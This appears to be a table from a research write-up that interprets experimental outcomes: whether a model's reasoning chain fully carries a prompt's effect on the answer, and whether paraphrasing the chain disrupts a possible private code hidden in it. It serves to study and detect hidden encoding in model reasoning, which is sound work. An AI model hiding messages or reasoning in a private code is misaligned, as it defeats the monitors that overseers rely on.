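| 2 and 3 differ, and the chain fits both prompts | The prompt has a direct effect, so the carrier claim is false for this model |
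| 2 and 3 differ, but the chain fits only one prompt | The prompt affects the answer after this text, but the carrier claim does not cover the case |
| 2 and 3 are equivalent | Any direct effect of this change to the prompt is smaller than the margin for these chains |
| 2 and 4 differ, but 2 and 3 are equivalent | The answer may depend on parts of the prompt that stayed the same, or the model may handle a chain without a prompt badly |
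| 2 and 5 differ | The wording matters, because of a private code, a reaction to style or a loss of meaning in the paraphrase |
| 2 and 5 are equivalent | The experiment found no sign of a code that paraphrasing would disrupt |
| A difference is not significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin | Inconclusive; the experiment needs more answers or more chains |
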